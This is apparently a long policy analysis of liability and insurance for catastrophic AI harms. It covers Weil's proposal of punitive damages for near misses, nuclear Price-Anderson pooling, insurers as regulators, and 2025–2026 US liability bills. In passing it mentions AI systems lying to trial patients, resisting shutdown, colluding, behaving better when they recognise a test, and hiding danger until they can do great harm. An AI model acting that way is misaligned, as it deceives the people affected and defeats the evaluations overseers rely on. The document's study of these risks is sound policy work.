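The $10 million figure comes from the values that American regulators place on a life, not from tort law. In nearly every state, tort law allows no damages for what a life was worth to the person who lost it, though relatives can sue for their own losses. Weil points out that a quick and painless extinction would therefore produce zero damages, since it would leave no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. He doubts that a court would reach that result, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

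N also depends on how large a harm can be before it is no longer compensable. Weil said in the AXRP interview that insurance policies then covered at most around $10 billion, although his paper used a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by buying more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms larger than that. Developers would then have a reason, which they otherwise lack, to seek as much insurance as they could get.

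### How often near misses have to happen

Weil's post defines CT in two ways. In one place, CT is the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. In another, Weil writes that estimating CT is "just a matter" of working out how much harm the system has actually done. The choice between these definitions can change the award a hundredfold.

Suppose the system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a near miss, which would do $10 million of harm. If CT is the harm that occurred, it is $10 million, and the claimants receive $80 billion between them. The developer has only a 10 per cent chance of paying this, so its expected bill is $8 billion, a tenth of what it should be. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it is $1 million. The award is then ten times larger, at $800 billion, and the expected bill is the correct $80 billion. This reading follows the economists'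 usual rule of dividing by the chance of having to pay, but no developer has $800 billion to pay such an award.

The table assumes that the developer can pay up to $131 billion, which is the cash Anthropic had.

| Chance of a near miss | Award if CT is actual harm | Expected bill | Award if CT is expected harm | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
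| 50% | $80 billion | $40 billion | $160 billion | $65.5 billion |
| 10% | $80 billion | $8 billion | $800 billion | $13.1 billion |
| 1% | $80 billion | $0.8 billion | $8 trillion | $1.3 billion |

Under both readings, developers pay too little when near misses are rare. Weil's examples don't settle which reading he prefers. In his August 2024 essay, 100 people in the clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would award each person $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in all, which equals N. This award follows the actual-harm reading, and it makes the developer pay for the full risk only if the failed trial was certain to happen.

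By July 2025 he was using arithmetic that fits the other reading. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he considered a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe when the most anyone could pay was $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. For expected damages of $1 trillion per near miss to match that, a near miss would need a 1 per cent chance of happening, ten times that of the catastrophe. In general, if a catastrophe would do n times as much harm as anyone could pay for, near misses have to be n times as likely as the catastrophe.

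For human extinction, n is very large. A developer with $131 billion to lose would have to expect near misses to be about 610,000 times as likely as extinction. If the risk of extinction is one in a million, near misses need a 61 per cent chance of happening. If it is 1 in 100,000, even a near miss that is sure to happen would not be enough. Weil acknowledged in the 2025 interview that his proposal could not cover a system with a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. For such a system, N would be $4 quadrillion, more than 30 times the world's annual output.

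However, full charging may be unnecessary. Weil replies that if the most useful precautions are cheap, a developer will take them even when its expected bill is well below N. This argument holds on the actual-harm reading. With a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, halving the extinction risk would still save the developer $4 billion, enough to pay for a lot of safety work. On the expected-harm reading, the argument fails once the award exceeds the developer's assets, because halving the risk would cut the award from $800 billion to $400 billion and the developer would lose its $131 billion either way.

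Neither reading helps if nobody can recognise a near miss. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Nathan Labenz, who hosted the 2025 interview, raised a similar difficulty when he asked what the clinical trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that this depends mainly on what the system could have done. If it could not have built a bioweapon or seized resources on a large scale, its lies to patients reveal little about the risk of catastrophe. If it could have, and held back only because its goals happened to be narrow, the developer was lucky. This answer is sensible, but it makes the award depend on assessing the system's abilities and inclinations, which safety tests try to measure.

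### Measurement comes back in the courtroom

To award compensatory damages, a jury has to value an injury that somebody has suffered. To award Weil's punitive damages, it also has to estimate a probability that may be one in a million, and the award rises in proportion to that estimate. If one side's expert puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 100 million and the other's puts it at 1 in 10,000, N is $800 million under the first estimate and $8 trillion under the second.

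Weil proposes to narrow the range with two sets of model evaluations. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, one set would estimate the probability that the system is capable of causing one that way, and the other would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could. If the first probability is 1 per cent and the second is 1 in 10,000, that route adds one in a million to the risk. Evaluators would also look for broader signs of danger, such as seeking power, deceiving people, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems. Adding up the routes gives a lower limit for N, because evaluators can include only the routes they have thought of.

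The proposal therefore brings back the measured indicators that liability was supposed to make unnecessary, and multitask distortion with them. If a developer reduces the risk of catastrophe in a way that no evaluation detects, the jury's estimate of N doesn't fall, and the developer benefits only if the same work also prevents near misses. Evaluations can also make N look smaller than it is, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

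A partial measure may still be useful. In the invented example with γ = 0.5, suppose near misses are certain, the firm can pay, and the jury's estimate of N reflects only some of the benefit of e₂.

| Share of e₂'s benefit that the jury detects | e₁ | e₂ | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 1.33 | 12.67 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
| 100% | 1.33 | 5.33 | 18.67 |

Even a jury that detected a quarter of the benefit would do better than no liability, which gives 10.67. This supports Weil's proposal, although the numbers don't measure how much a jury would detect in practice.

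Measuring after an accident is also harder to game than measuring before release, because a developer can train its model to pass a published test but cannot know which tests an expert witness will run years later. The jury also has to assess only one system, and it knows one way that system failed. Weil argues on these grounds that juries would be better placed than regulators, who must estimate risks for many systems before any has failed. He adds that every policy on AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large that risk is.

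That last argument proves less than he suggests. A regulator deciding whether to require a $10 million precaution that would halve a risk of extinction only needs to know whether the precaution is worth its cost, and it would be whether the risk was 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10,000. A jury has to choose between those numbers, and its award would be 100 times larger at the higher risk.

Trout objects that courts' estimates would be improvised, would vary widely and would not use all the available information. Weil responds to the point about variation by arguing that developers react to the damages they expect on average, so juries may be inaccurate as long as they are not biased. But a limit on what a developer can pay lowers the expected payment even if juries are unbiased. Suppose that a jury is equally likely to set N at $8 billion or $152 billion, an average of $80 billion. A developer with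 $131 billion would pay either $8 billion or $131 billion, an average of $69.5 billion, and a wider spread around the same $80 billion would reduce the average payment further.

Hindsight could instead lead jurors to overestimate how dangerous a system looked beforehand, once they have heard how it deceived sick people. Weil wants them to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer made its decision, given what the developer knew or should have known. Evaluators could use the accident to choose which dangers to investigate, but they should not raise their estimates just because it happened.

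Limiting punitive damages to the risks a developer should have recognised, rather than all the risks it created, brings back some of the weaknesses of negligence. The developer's own research can become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The "should have known" standard reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, but courts will struggle to determine what a company would have learned from experiments it never ran.

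The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a version that leaves juries much less to estimate. According to AXRP, it would increase punitive damages by a fixed formula for each item that applied on a checklist of ways an AI system could become catastrophic. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the items, such as whether a system is improving itself, don't have yes-or-no answers. He would accept a simpler formula than his own if it tracked the risk well, and thinks a legislature could require juries to use it. A checklist would be easier to apply, but developers would know in advance which items to avoid.

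### Removing the warning and keeping the danger

In the AXRP interview, Weil described three options for a company whose new model shows signs of misbehaviour. The cheapest is to train away the specific behaviour observed, using human feedback, but he thought this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. Retraining the model from an earlier stage costs more, and waiting until researchers understand such models better costs the most.

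Punitive damages could make that option more attractive. On the actual-harm reading, the developer's expected bill is the chance of a near miss multiplied by N. If that chance is 10 per cent, halving it saves $4 billion, the same as halving the risk of extinction. The developer will choose whichever is cheaper, and it is usually cheaper to reduce the chance of a near miss without reducing the risk of extinction. On the expected-harm reading, reducing the chance of a near miss saves nothing in punitive damages, because each award rises to offset it. But this protection also disappears once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. The developer then saves money by making near misses less likely, but not by reducing the risk of extinction.

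In a forum comment, Weil called this danger a "Goodhart problem", after the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He said this was why the formula must put heavy weight on elasticity. If the cheapest way to avoid an injury would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the injury's elasticity is low and the claimant receives less.

The elasticity term is only a partial answer, because it depends on each injury's elasticity relative to the average. It can move damages from B to A, but the total remains N. If every elasticity in the example were ten times smaller, A's would be 0.1, B's 0.0375 and the average 0.05. A would still receive $32 billion and B $48 billion, even though avoiding their injuries would do very little to prevent extinction.

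A court could multiply by EP alone instead of EP/EA. In the original example, A would then receive $16 billion and B $24 billion. The developer would pay less for injuries that had little in common with a catastrophe, but the damages would cover only half of the $80 billion risk, whereas multiplying by EP/EA would cover all of it.

The elasticity is also hard to define, because it depends on the precaution as well as the injury. Training away one kind of lie or redesigning the whole model might each have protected the patients, but the two would have had very different effects on the risk of catastrophe. Weil says he means the most cost-effective precautions. A jury would therefore have to decide which those were and estimate how much each would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe that never happened, and no experiment could check its answer.

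Developers can also hide near misses. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that it reported to California. If each incident could lead to an award of billions of dollars, companies would have far more reason to hide them. Weil's proposal therefore needs a duty to report incidents, with a much lower threshold than the one in California's SB 53.

### The constitutional limits

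American courts generally award punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, meaning a conscious disregard for the risk. An AI developer that took every well-established precaution would not owe them, however dangerous its system was. Weil wants to remove this requirement. The requirement has no role in Polinsky and Shavell's theory, because a careful injurer can escape liability as easily as a malicious one. Calandrillo (2012), a law professor who also uses economic reasoning, finds that deterrence does not justify it.

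Judges have not taken this advice in the decades since Polinsky and Shavell gave it. Many people think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval, and punishing a company that did nothing reckless seems wrong to them. Weil considers strict liability for advanced AI a fairly modest request of the courts, but he thinks they are unlikely to change the rules on punitive damages and expects that change to need legislation. State legislatures could pass it, although he concedes that their tort reforms almost always make suing harder.

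States are still bound by the US Constitution, however, and the Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a buyer whose new car had lost $4,000 in value because BMW had secretly repainted it, a ratio of 500 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards with ratios above single digits would be acceptable. Weil's clinical trial example has a ratio of 200 to 1, and the extinction example has ratios of 16,000 to 1 and 6,000 to 1.

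The Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, a ratio of 526 to 1, partly because TXO's fraud would have cost its victim millions if it had succeeded. This is the best precedent for Weil's proposal. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court gives the most weight to how blameworthy the conduct was. A developer held strictly liable despite taking reasonable care would be among the least blameworthy defendants.

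*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a bigger obstacle than the ratios. The Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Extinction would have harmed claimant A, but A's share of the expected loss is one millionth of $10 million, or $10, so nearly all of the $32 billion would be for the risk to everyone else.

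Trout's first objection is that the proposal is unprecedented, may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil accepts that the changes are large, but replies that a statute would warn companies in advance, which might remove much of the Court's concern about fair notice. He also expects little effect outside AI, because regulation already displaces tort law for many other catastrophic risks. His point about notice seems right, but it doesn't address *Williams*. Unless the Court changed its mind, a legislature would probably do better to collect the money as a charge on risk, payable to the state, so that nobody had to justify it by one claimant's injuries. That would be a tax triggered by an accident, and it would raise its own constitutional questions.

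### Can the developer pay?

If near misses are common, the largest developers could pay some of these awards. Anthropic could have paid $80 billion from the cash it held in October 2026. Very few other AI companies could have, and a start-up with $50 million would be as judgment-proof after a near miss as after a catastrophe. Weil proposes punitive damages because firms could not pay for a catastrophe, but his proposal still depends on their being able to pay very large awards.

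Insurance would cover only part of the award. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats $20 billion as a sum that insurers could feasibly cover, entirely or mostly, but that is only a quarter of the award in the example. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages for their own misconduct. Weil wants to require developers to carry insurance, partly because an insurer might be more cautious than a developer that dismisses the risk of catastrophe. If the insurance excluded punitive damages, the insurer would have no financial stake in the catastrophic risks that those damages represent.

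A punitive award that bankrupts a developer still deters it, but the claimants might collect little. Under American law, when a company is liquidated in bankruptcy, ordinary creditors are paid before anyone owed punitive damages. A developer's suppliers of computing power would therefore be paid first, so claimants would have less reason to sue.

The opposite problem is that a claimant with $2 million of injuries could receive $32 billion. Weil's 2024 paper discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Oregon already keeps most of each punitive award for public purposes. The developer pays the same amount whoever receives it, so the fund would not weaken deterrence if claimants kept enough to make suing worthwhile.

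Trout's remaining objection is that the awards would be an indirect and noisy signal to developers, who might consider good lawyers a safer investment than precautions. This is plausible given the amounts involved. With $80 billion at stake, a legal team that cut the chance of losing by 10 percentage points would be worth $8 billion. Every large lawsuit creates some incentive of this kind, but it is stronger when the award depends on a probability for which experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Polinsky and Shavell also warn that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on its shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible. A company's liability can have little effect on the people who choose its precautions, as was the case with BP's managers.

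### Catastrophes that give no warning

Some dangerous systems might never cause a near miss. A capable AI system could avoid correction by behaving well until it was able to do great harm, and a terrorist's first engineered virus might be the one that spread. Weil accepts that his proposal would not reduce such risks.

Weil argues that punitive damages can make developers more careful even if near misses are rare or never happen, because developers respond to the prospect of having to pay. In theory, a developer might take so much care that no court ever had to award the damages. But this works only if developers believe near misses are likely, and those most confident in their systems will be the least likely to believe that. Developers also need to know the rule beforehand. Courts can announce a rule only by deciding a case, which may take years, so Weil wants legislatures to act before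 the first near miss.

Weil's proposal has kept its main elements since 2024. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he again combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Ramakrishnan cites the original paper under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. But Weil now relies less on punitive damages for the worst cases. In the July 2026 essay, he still supports them for near misses and writes that "the tail calls for different tools", such as making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

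Instead of relying on near misses, Trout would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The fee would not depend on warnings or on one jury's estimate, and the government would collect it while the developer could still pay. But its accuracy would depend on the survey and its estimates of computing power, so the proposal is incompatible with the idea that liability can work without measurement.

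Weil prefers to keep liability and add a regulator as a backstop. In his 2025 description, the regulator would mainly decide how much insurance a developer needed. If it concluded that insurance and punitive damages could not control the risk from a particular system, it could ask a court to impose conditions or forbid the developer to train or release it. The regulator would have to make that case before anything had gone wrong, using its own estimate of the risk.

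## Nuclear power's capped liability and pooled insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides for nuclear accidents too costly for any one company to pay for. It makes reactor owners arrange coverage before anything goes wrong, whereas Weil would make AI developers pay after a near miss. Congress passed the Act partly because electricity companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which insurers were not selling. Several writers now want a version of the Act for AI.

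### Who pays after an American accident

The owner of each reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more harm than that, every reactor owner in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that this may still be too little, they owe up to 5 per cent more, about $7.9 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counts 95 reactors in the pool, so the most that victims can collect is

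$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

That is also the cap on liability. Above it the owners owe nothing, and Congress has promised only to consider further relief.

The Act channels liability to the operator. The operator's insurance pays even when a supplier is at fault, such as the company that built the reactor, so victims have one place to claim.

The payments collected after an accident are the same for every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). An owner with a perfect safety record therefore pays as much per reactor as the owner whose plant failed.

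| Harm to the public | Owner of one reactor pays | Owner of ten reactors pays | Harm nobody has to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $47 million | $474 million | $0 |
| $16.3 billion | $166 million | $1.66 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $166 million | $1.66 billion | $83.7 billion |

A company whose only reactor caused $16.3 billion of harm would pay about 1 per cent of it. It would also lose the reactor, and that loss may be a stronger deterrent than the payment.

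### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million of cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, so the other reactor owners never had to contribute.

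Under the Act, an operator can argue that it was not at fault unless the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which depends on measured radiation and damage outside the plant. The Commission decided that Three Mile Island, the most famous accident in the American nuclear industry, did not qualify. OpenAI's break-in similarly fell below California's threshold.

Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), strictly liable without a cap, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. In December 2023 the government put the total cost of the 2011 meltdowns at ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion. TEPCO's net assets a year before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion. The state advanced the compensation and took control of the company.

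About ¥8 trillion of the total is for dismantling the plant, which Price-Anderson would not cover. The rest is still more than six times the American pool. Europe's arrangements are smaller than the American pool. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, sets minimum tiers of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

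### Why owners watch one another

In a blog post on AI insurance, Reddy makes the usual argument for pooling, that owners who must help pay for each other's accidents have reason to monitor each other's safety. This is correct, but the incentive is small for any one owner. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that exhausts the pool. Inspections that halved this chance at one plant would save the owner of another reactor about $8,300 a year. Across all 95 reactors, the saving is nearly $790,000. Inspections costing $200,000 would be worth it for the group, but no single-reactor owner would pay for them alone.

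The history is consistent with this arithmetic. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but Trout points out that the owners formed no mutual insurer or effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island. The other owners paid nothing through the pool for that accident, but it brought public hostility and tighter regulation, which hurt the whole industry's profits. Fear for their shared reputation probably did more than shared liability to make the owners act. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge, other owners pressed them to settle.

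After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and shares good practices. It relies mostly on peer pressure. In one case, after managers ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

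INPO also has financial leverage. The Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each site, and the only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the plant owners. NEIL requires INPO membership and uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of a federal regulator that can revoke licences. NEIL covers damage to the owners' own plants, so the industry's most admired private regulation developed around first-party insurance rather than liability to the public.

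### Is the cap a subsidy?

The Price-Anderson cap is a subsidy, as critics say, in the plain sense that victims or taxpayers bear any harm above $16.3 billion. Its size depends on the probability of an accident that exceeds the cap, which nobody can measure well. If an accident that would leave $100 billion unpaid has a 1 in 100,000 chance per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $1 million per reactor a year, close to the $1.1 million that the average single-reactor site pays for its private insurance. It falls to $100,000 if the chance is 1 in a million and rises to $10 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

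Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the cap need not make firms less careful. A firm's assets already limit what it can lose, so a cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, increases what is at stake. Trout also thinks firms run out of useful precautions, so raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would only make them do less of the dangerous activity.

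Strict liability is partly meant to reduce the amount of risky activity, and a cap can weaken that effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits the cap with encouraging private investment in nuclear power, which suggests that the cap increased the number of reactors. The additional reactors may have been beneficial overall, given the pollution from coal.

Price-Anderson also lacks half of what Trout's defence requires. Insurance premiums reflect a plant's safety for only the first $500 million of coverage. Nearly all the rest comes from equal payments by reactor owners, regardless of how careful each one was, so a rich owner has much less to lose than it would without the cap.

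Fukushima gives reason to doubt that removing a liability cap is enough to achieve much. TEPCO faced unlimited liability, and a calculation made for the company in 2008 showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. It had not built defences against such a wave when one struck three years later. One accident is not conclusive, but unlimited liability has little effect on a company that could pay only a small part of the cost.

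### Versions for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Trout's 2024 proposal follows the Act closely. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. They alone would be liable and would have to carry insurance.

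Besides compensating victims, compulsory insurance makes developers pay a premium every year, even if their managers underestimate the danger. This is an advantage because the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that underestimates the danger most.

Making developers exclusively liable avoids disputes over who should pay and lets insurers commit more money to each developer. It also gives the companies that adapt and deploy the models less reason to be careful. Trout accepts this because users and deployers can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. Someone would still have to define a critical occurrence. Trout suggests using monetary thresholds, particular technical failures and threats to critical infrastructure, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over such definitions.

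For losses that private insurers cannot cover, Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would have the federal government insure the insurers. Trout would have it insure developers directly, in return for the survey-based fee on each training run. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. Respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say. Part of the payment depends on

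log (share who gave the answer / share whom respondents predicted would give it).

If 30 per cent of experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000 when the group had predicted that 10 per cent would, each of those experts scores log 3, or about 1.1. An answer that is more common than expected is a sign of private knowledge. Developers would have a reason to play down the danger, so the government could leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating its fee.

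The method rewards experts for honest answers, but those answers could still all be wrong. A more basic problem is that the proposed fee could have a similar flaw to one Trout criticises in the old federal nuclear fee. That fee was a fixed multiple of a plant's power output, which Trout says gave owners no reason to be careful about anything except size. The proposal's recommended fee depends on training compute, and its sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Unless the survey also asked about each developer's precautions, a company could lower its fee mainly by training smaller models.

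The fees would help pay for safety research. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. The government therefore adds the most money where several companies want the same research.

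### When insurers regulate well

An insurer can reduce its claims by making customers safer or by helping them avoid blame. Trout (2025) examines what makes insurers favor improving safety. Strict liability helps because it leaves less to dispute in court. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may prefer low safety standards, since courts judge each firm by what the others do.

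Large policies help too, because an insurer that could be ruined by one accident cannot wait to learn the risk from claims. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites are consistent with this. Such insurance seems to have reduced rare disasters such as oil spills, but did little about frequent small releases and sometimes made them worse.

Trout therefore opposes a broad requirement that many AI companies carry perhaps $100 million of cover, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout prefers a rule that would apply to a few frontier developers, require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and ban both the exclusions and self-insurance through subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, or $18 million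 to $30 million for $300 million. Few would sell much more than $500 million of cover, so the government would have to press developers to form a mutual or force insurers into a joint pool.

### Inspections and indicators return

Any insurer must set the premium before harm occurs, so it needs something to measure. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the first $500 million of cover, sends its own engineers to inspect each plant. They produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. Rune Kvist, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand", and the start-up pairs its policies with its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

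These are privately run metric-based rules, and they can cause the same distortion. In the invented example, a fully insured developer whose premium depended only on measured effort did no unmeasured work, and net value was 8. If the developer instead bore half of any loss, it would gain 4 from a unit of either kind of effort and choose 2.67 units of each, raising net value to 16. But this remedy works only when the developer could pay half the loss, which it could not do in the catastrophes that call for pooled insurance.

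Trout replies that even crude prices are useful. A premium based on a company's size rises as it deploys more, so it discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't reflect precautions. Whether this helps depends on which companies leave the market. Suppose a careful developer causes $1 of expected harm per user and a careless one causes $5, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both $3 per user. If the careful firm earns $2 per user and the careless one earns $4, the careful firm quits and the careless one stays, which is worse than having no premium. If both earn $2, both quit, and society is better off because their combined harm exceeded their earnings.

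### Does money at stake improve the measures?

An insurer loses money if it relies on a poor indicator, but a regulator can keep one for decades without consequences for itself, as OSHA did with injury rates. Weil gives the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars and stays honest because the car insurers that fund it also pay for crashes.

The institute's history supports both sides of the argument. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating in a driver's-side crash test. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Manufacturers had strengthened the side that the test measured, which is an example of multitask distortion. The institute then began to rate the passenger side too. It could discover the problem because it could crash cars and compare its tests with a steady supply of real accidents.

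Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, yet they seem to have judged the overall risk well. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. Some of this may have been luck, because insurers add a margin for uncertainty and will look accurate whenever the official estimate is too optimistic.

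The ratings of individual plants are harder to check. The Engineering Rating Factor agrees fairly well with the Commission's reports and INPO's safety index, which is reassuring, but all three could miss the same fault if their inspectors have similar training. American Nuclear Insurers insured the operator of Three Mile Island when the reactor failed, and Trout grants that sceptics have a point about this.

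Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and perhaps a closer one. Insurers have sold it for over two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, find that most still judge a customer's security by a long questionnaire and set the premium by revenue or industry, so better security earns little discount. Insurers fear that closer inspection would drive customers to a competitor. Some of the lawyers that insurers supply after a breach also discourage investigators from recording what went wrong, in case the victims sue. The insurers then lose data that would show which precautions work.

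Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now require proven protections such as a second login step. Cyber insurance has also been profitable in most years, but an insurer can profit by excluding the worst losses, so profit is weak evidence that customers became safer. The continuous scanning is better evidence for Trout, though insurers took a long time to adopt it.

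Insurers can also exclude a risk from coverage, which leaves them no reason to study it. State regulators have reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude damage by AI (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

Governments can make insurers consider dangers they would rather ignore. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required most insurers in its terrorism programme to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. The 2026 scenario includes a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia. In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Daniel Carpenter proposes similar exercises for AI disasters. Such exercises are inexpensive, and the insurers' record suggests that they could be useful. Insurers priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they had thought about them, but until September 2001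 they included terrorism cover at no extra charge.

On balance, this evidence supports specialised insurers with large exposures, few competitors and expert inspectors much more than it supports ordinary insurers selling small policies to many AI companies.

### A mutual insurer for rivals

Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose that frontier developers insure one another. The mutual insurer would enforce standards, pool safety research and have members review each other's incidents. All three authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance, since Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Trout works there. Trout's 2025 research predates the job, and the company did not fund it.

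A mutual has a clear advantage over an outside insurer because most of the people who understand frontier models work for its members. With so few members, each would also have far more reason to inspect the others than reactor owners do. Each of five equal members would bear a fifth of any pooled loss, while the owner of one reactor bears about a ninety-fifth.

But five developers would spread risk poorly, because one catastrophe could exhaust the fund and similar models may fail in similar ways. Many American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they created INPO, so they lost little by showing each other their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to open their unreleased models to rivals. They might prefer to agree on an easy standard they all already met, or on an expensive one that kept newcomers out. Trout expects the threat of government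 action to keep such a body honest, as it did in nuclear power.

Any insurer would also need data on past AI incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer California's reporting rules to wider liability, largely because cyber insurers worked for years without such data. Trout also supports transparency rules. An insurer that relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed most of the losses of control that the company reported to California.

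## Liability bills and safe harbours for AI, 2025 to 2026

An insurer can't price an AI developer's liability without knowing what the developer would owe, and American law has not settled that. In 2025 and 2026, politicians and campaigners drafted some bills that would make AI developers easier to sue and others that would protect developers from suits if they met a standard. None appears to have become law by early December 2026. Under most of these bills, whether the developer pays depends on a number or a checklist, so they would make metric-based rules part of liability law.

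### The Trump administration's preference for lawsuits

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm. It threatened consequences but did not specify them.

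Legal experts doubt that existing law is adequate. According to Eastland, cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone responsible for what an agent does, and there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports the same concern. The main federal hacking law, for example, applies to people who enter a computer intentionally, so it is hard to apply when an agent does so without being told to. If Ryan Calo is right that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, preferring existing liability law mostly means preferring negligence.

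Tort law is also mainly state law, so a federal statute could weaken it by accident or on purpose. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also create a duty of care and displace some state AI rules. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) says a general clause in the draft may leave states' ordinary consumer protection law largely intact.

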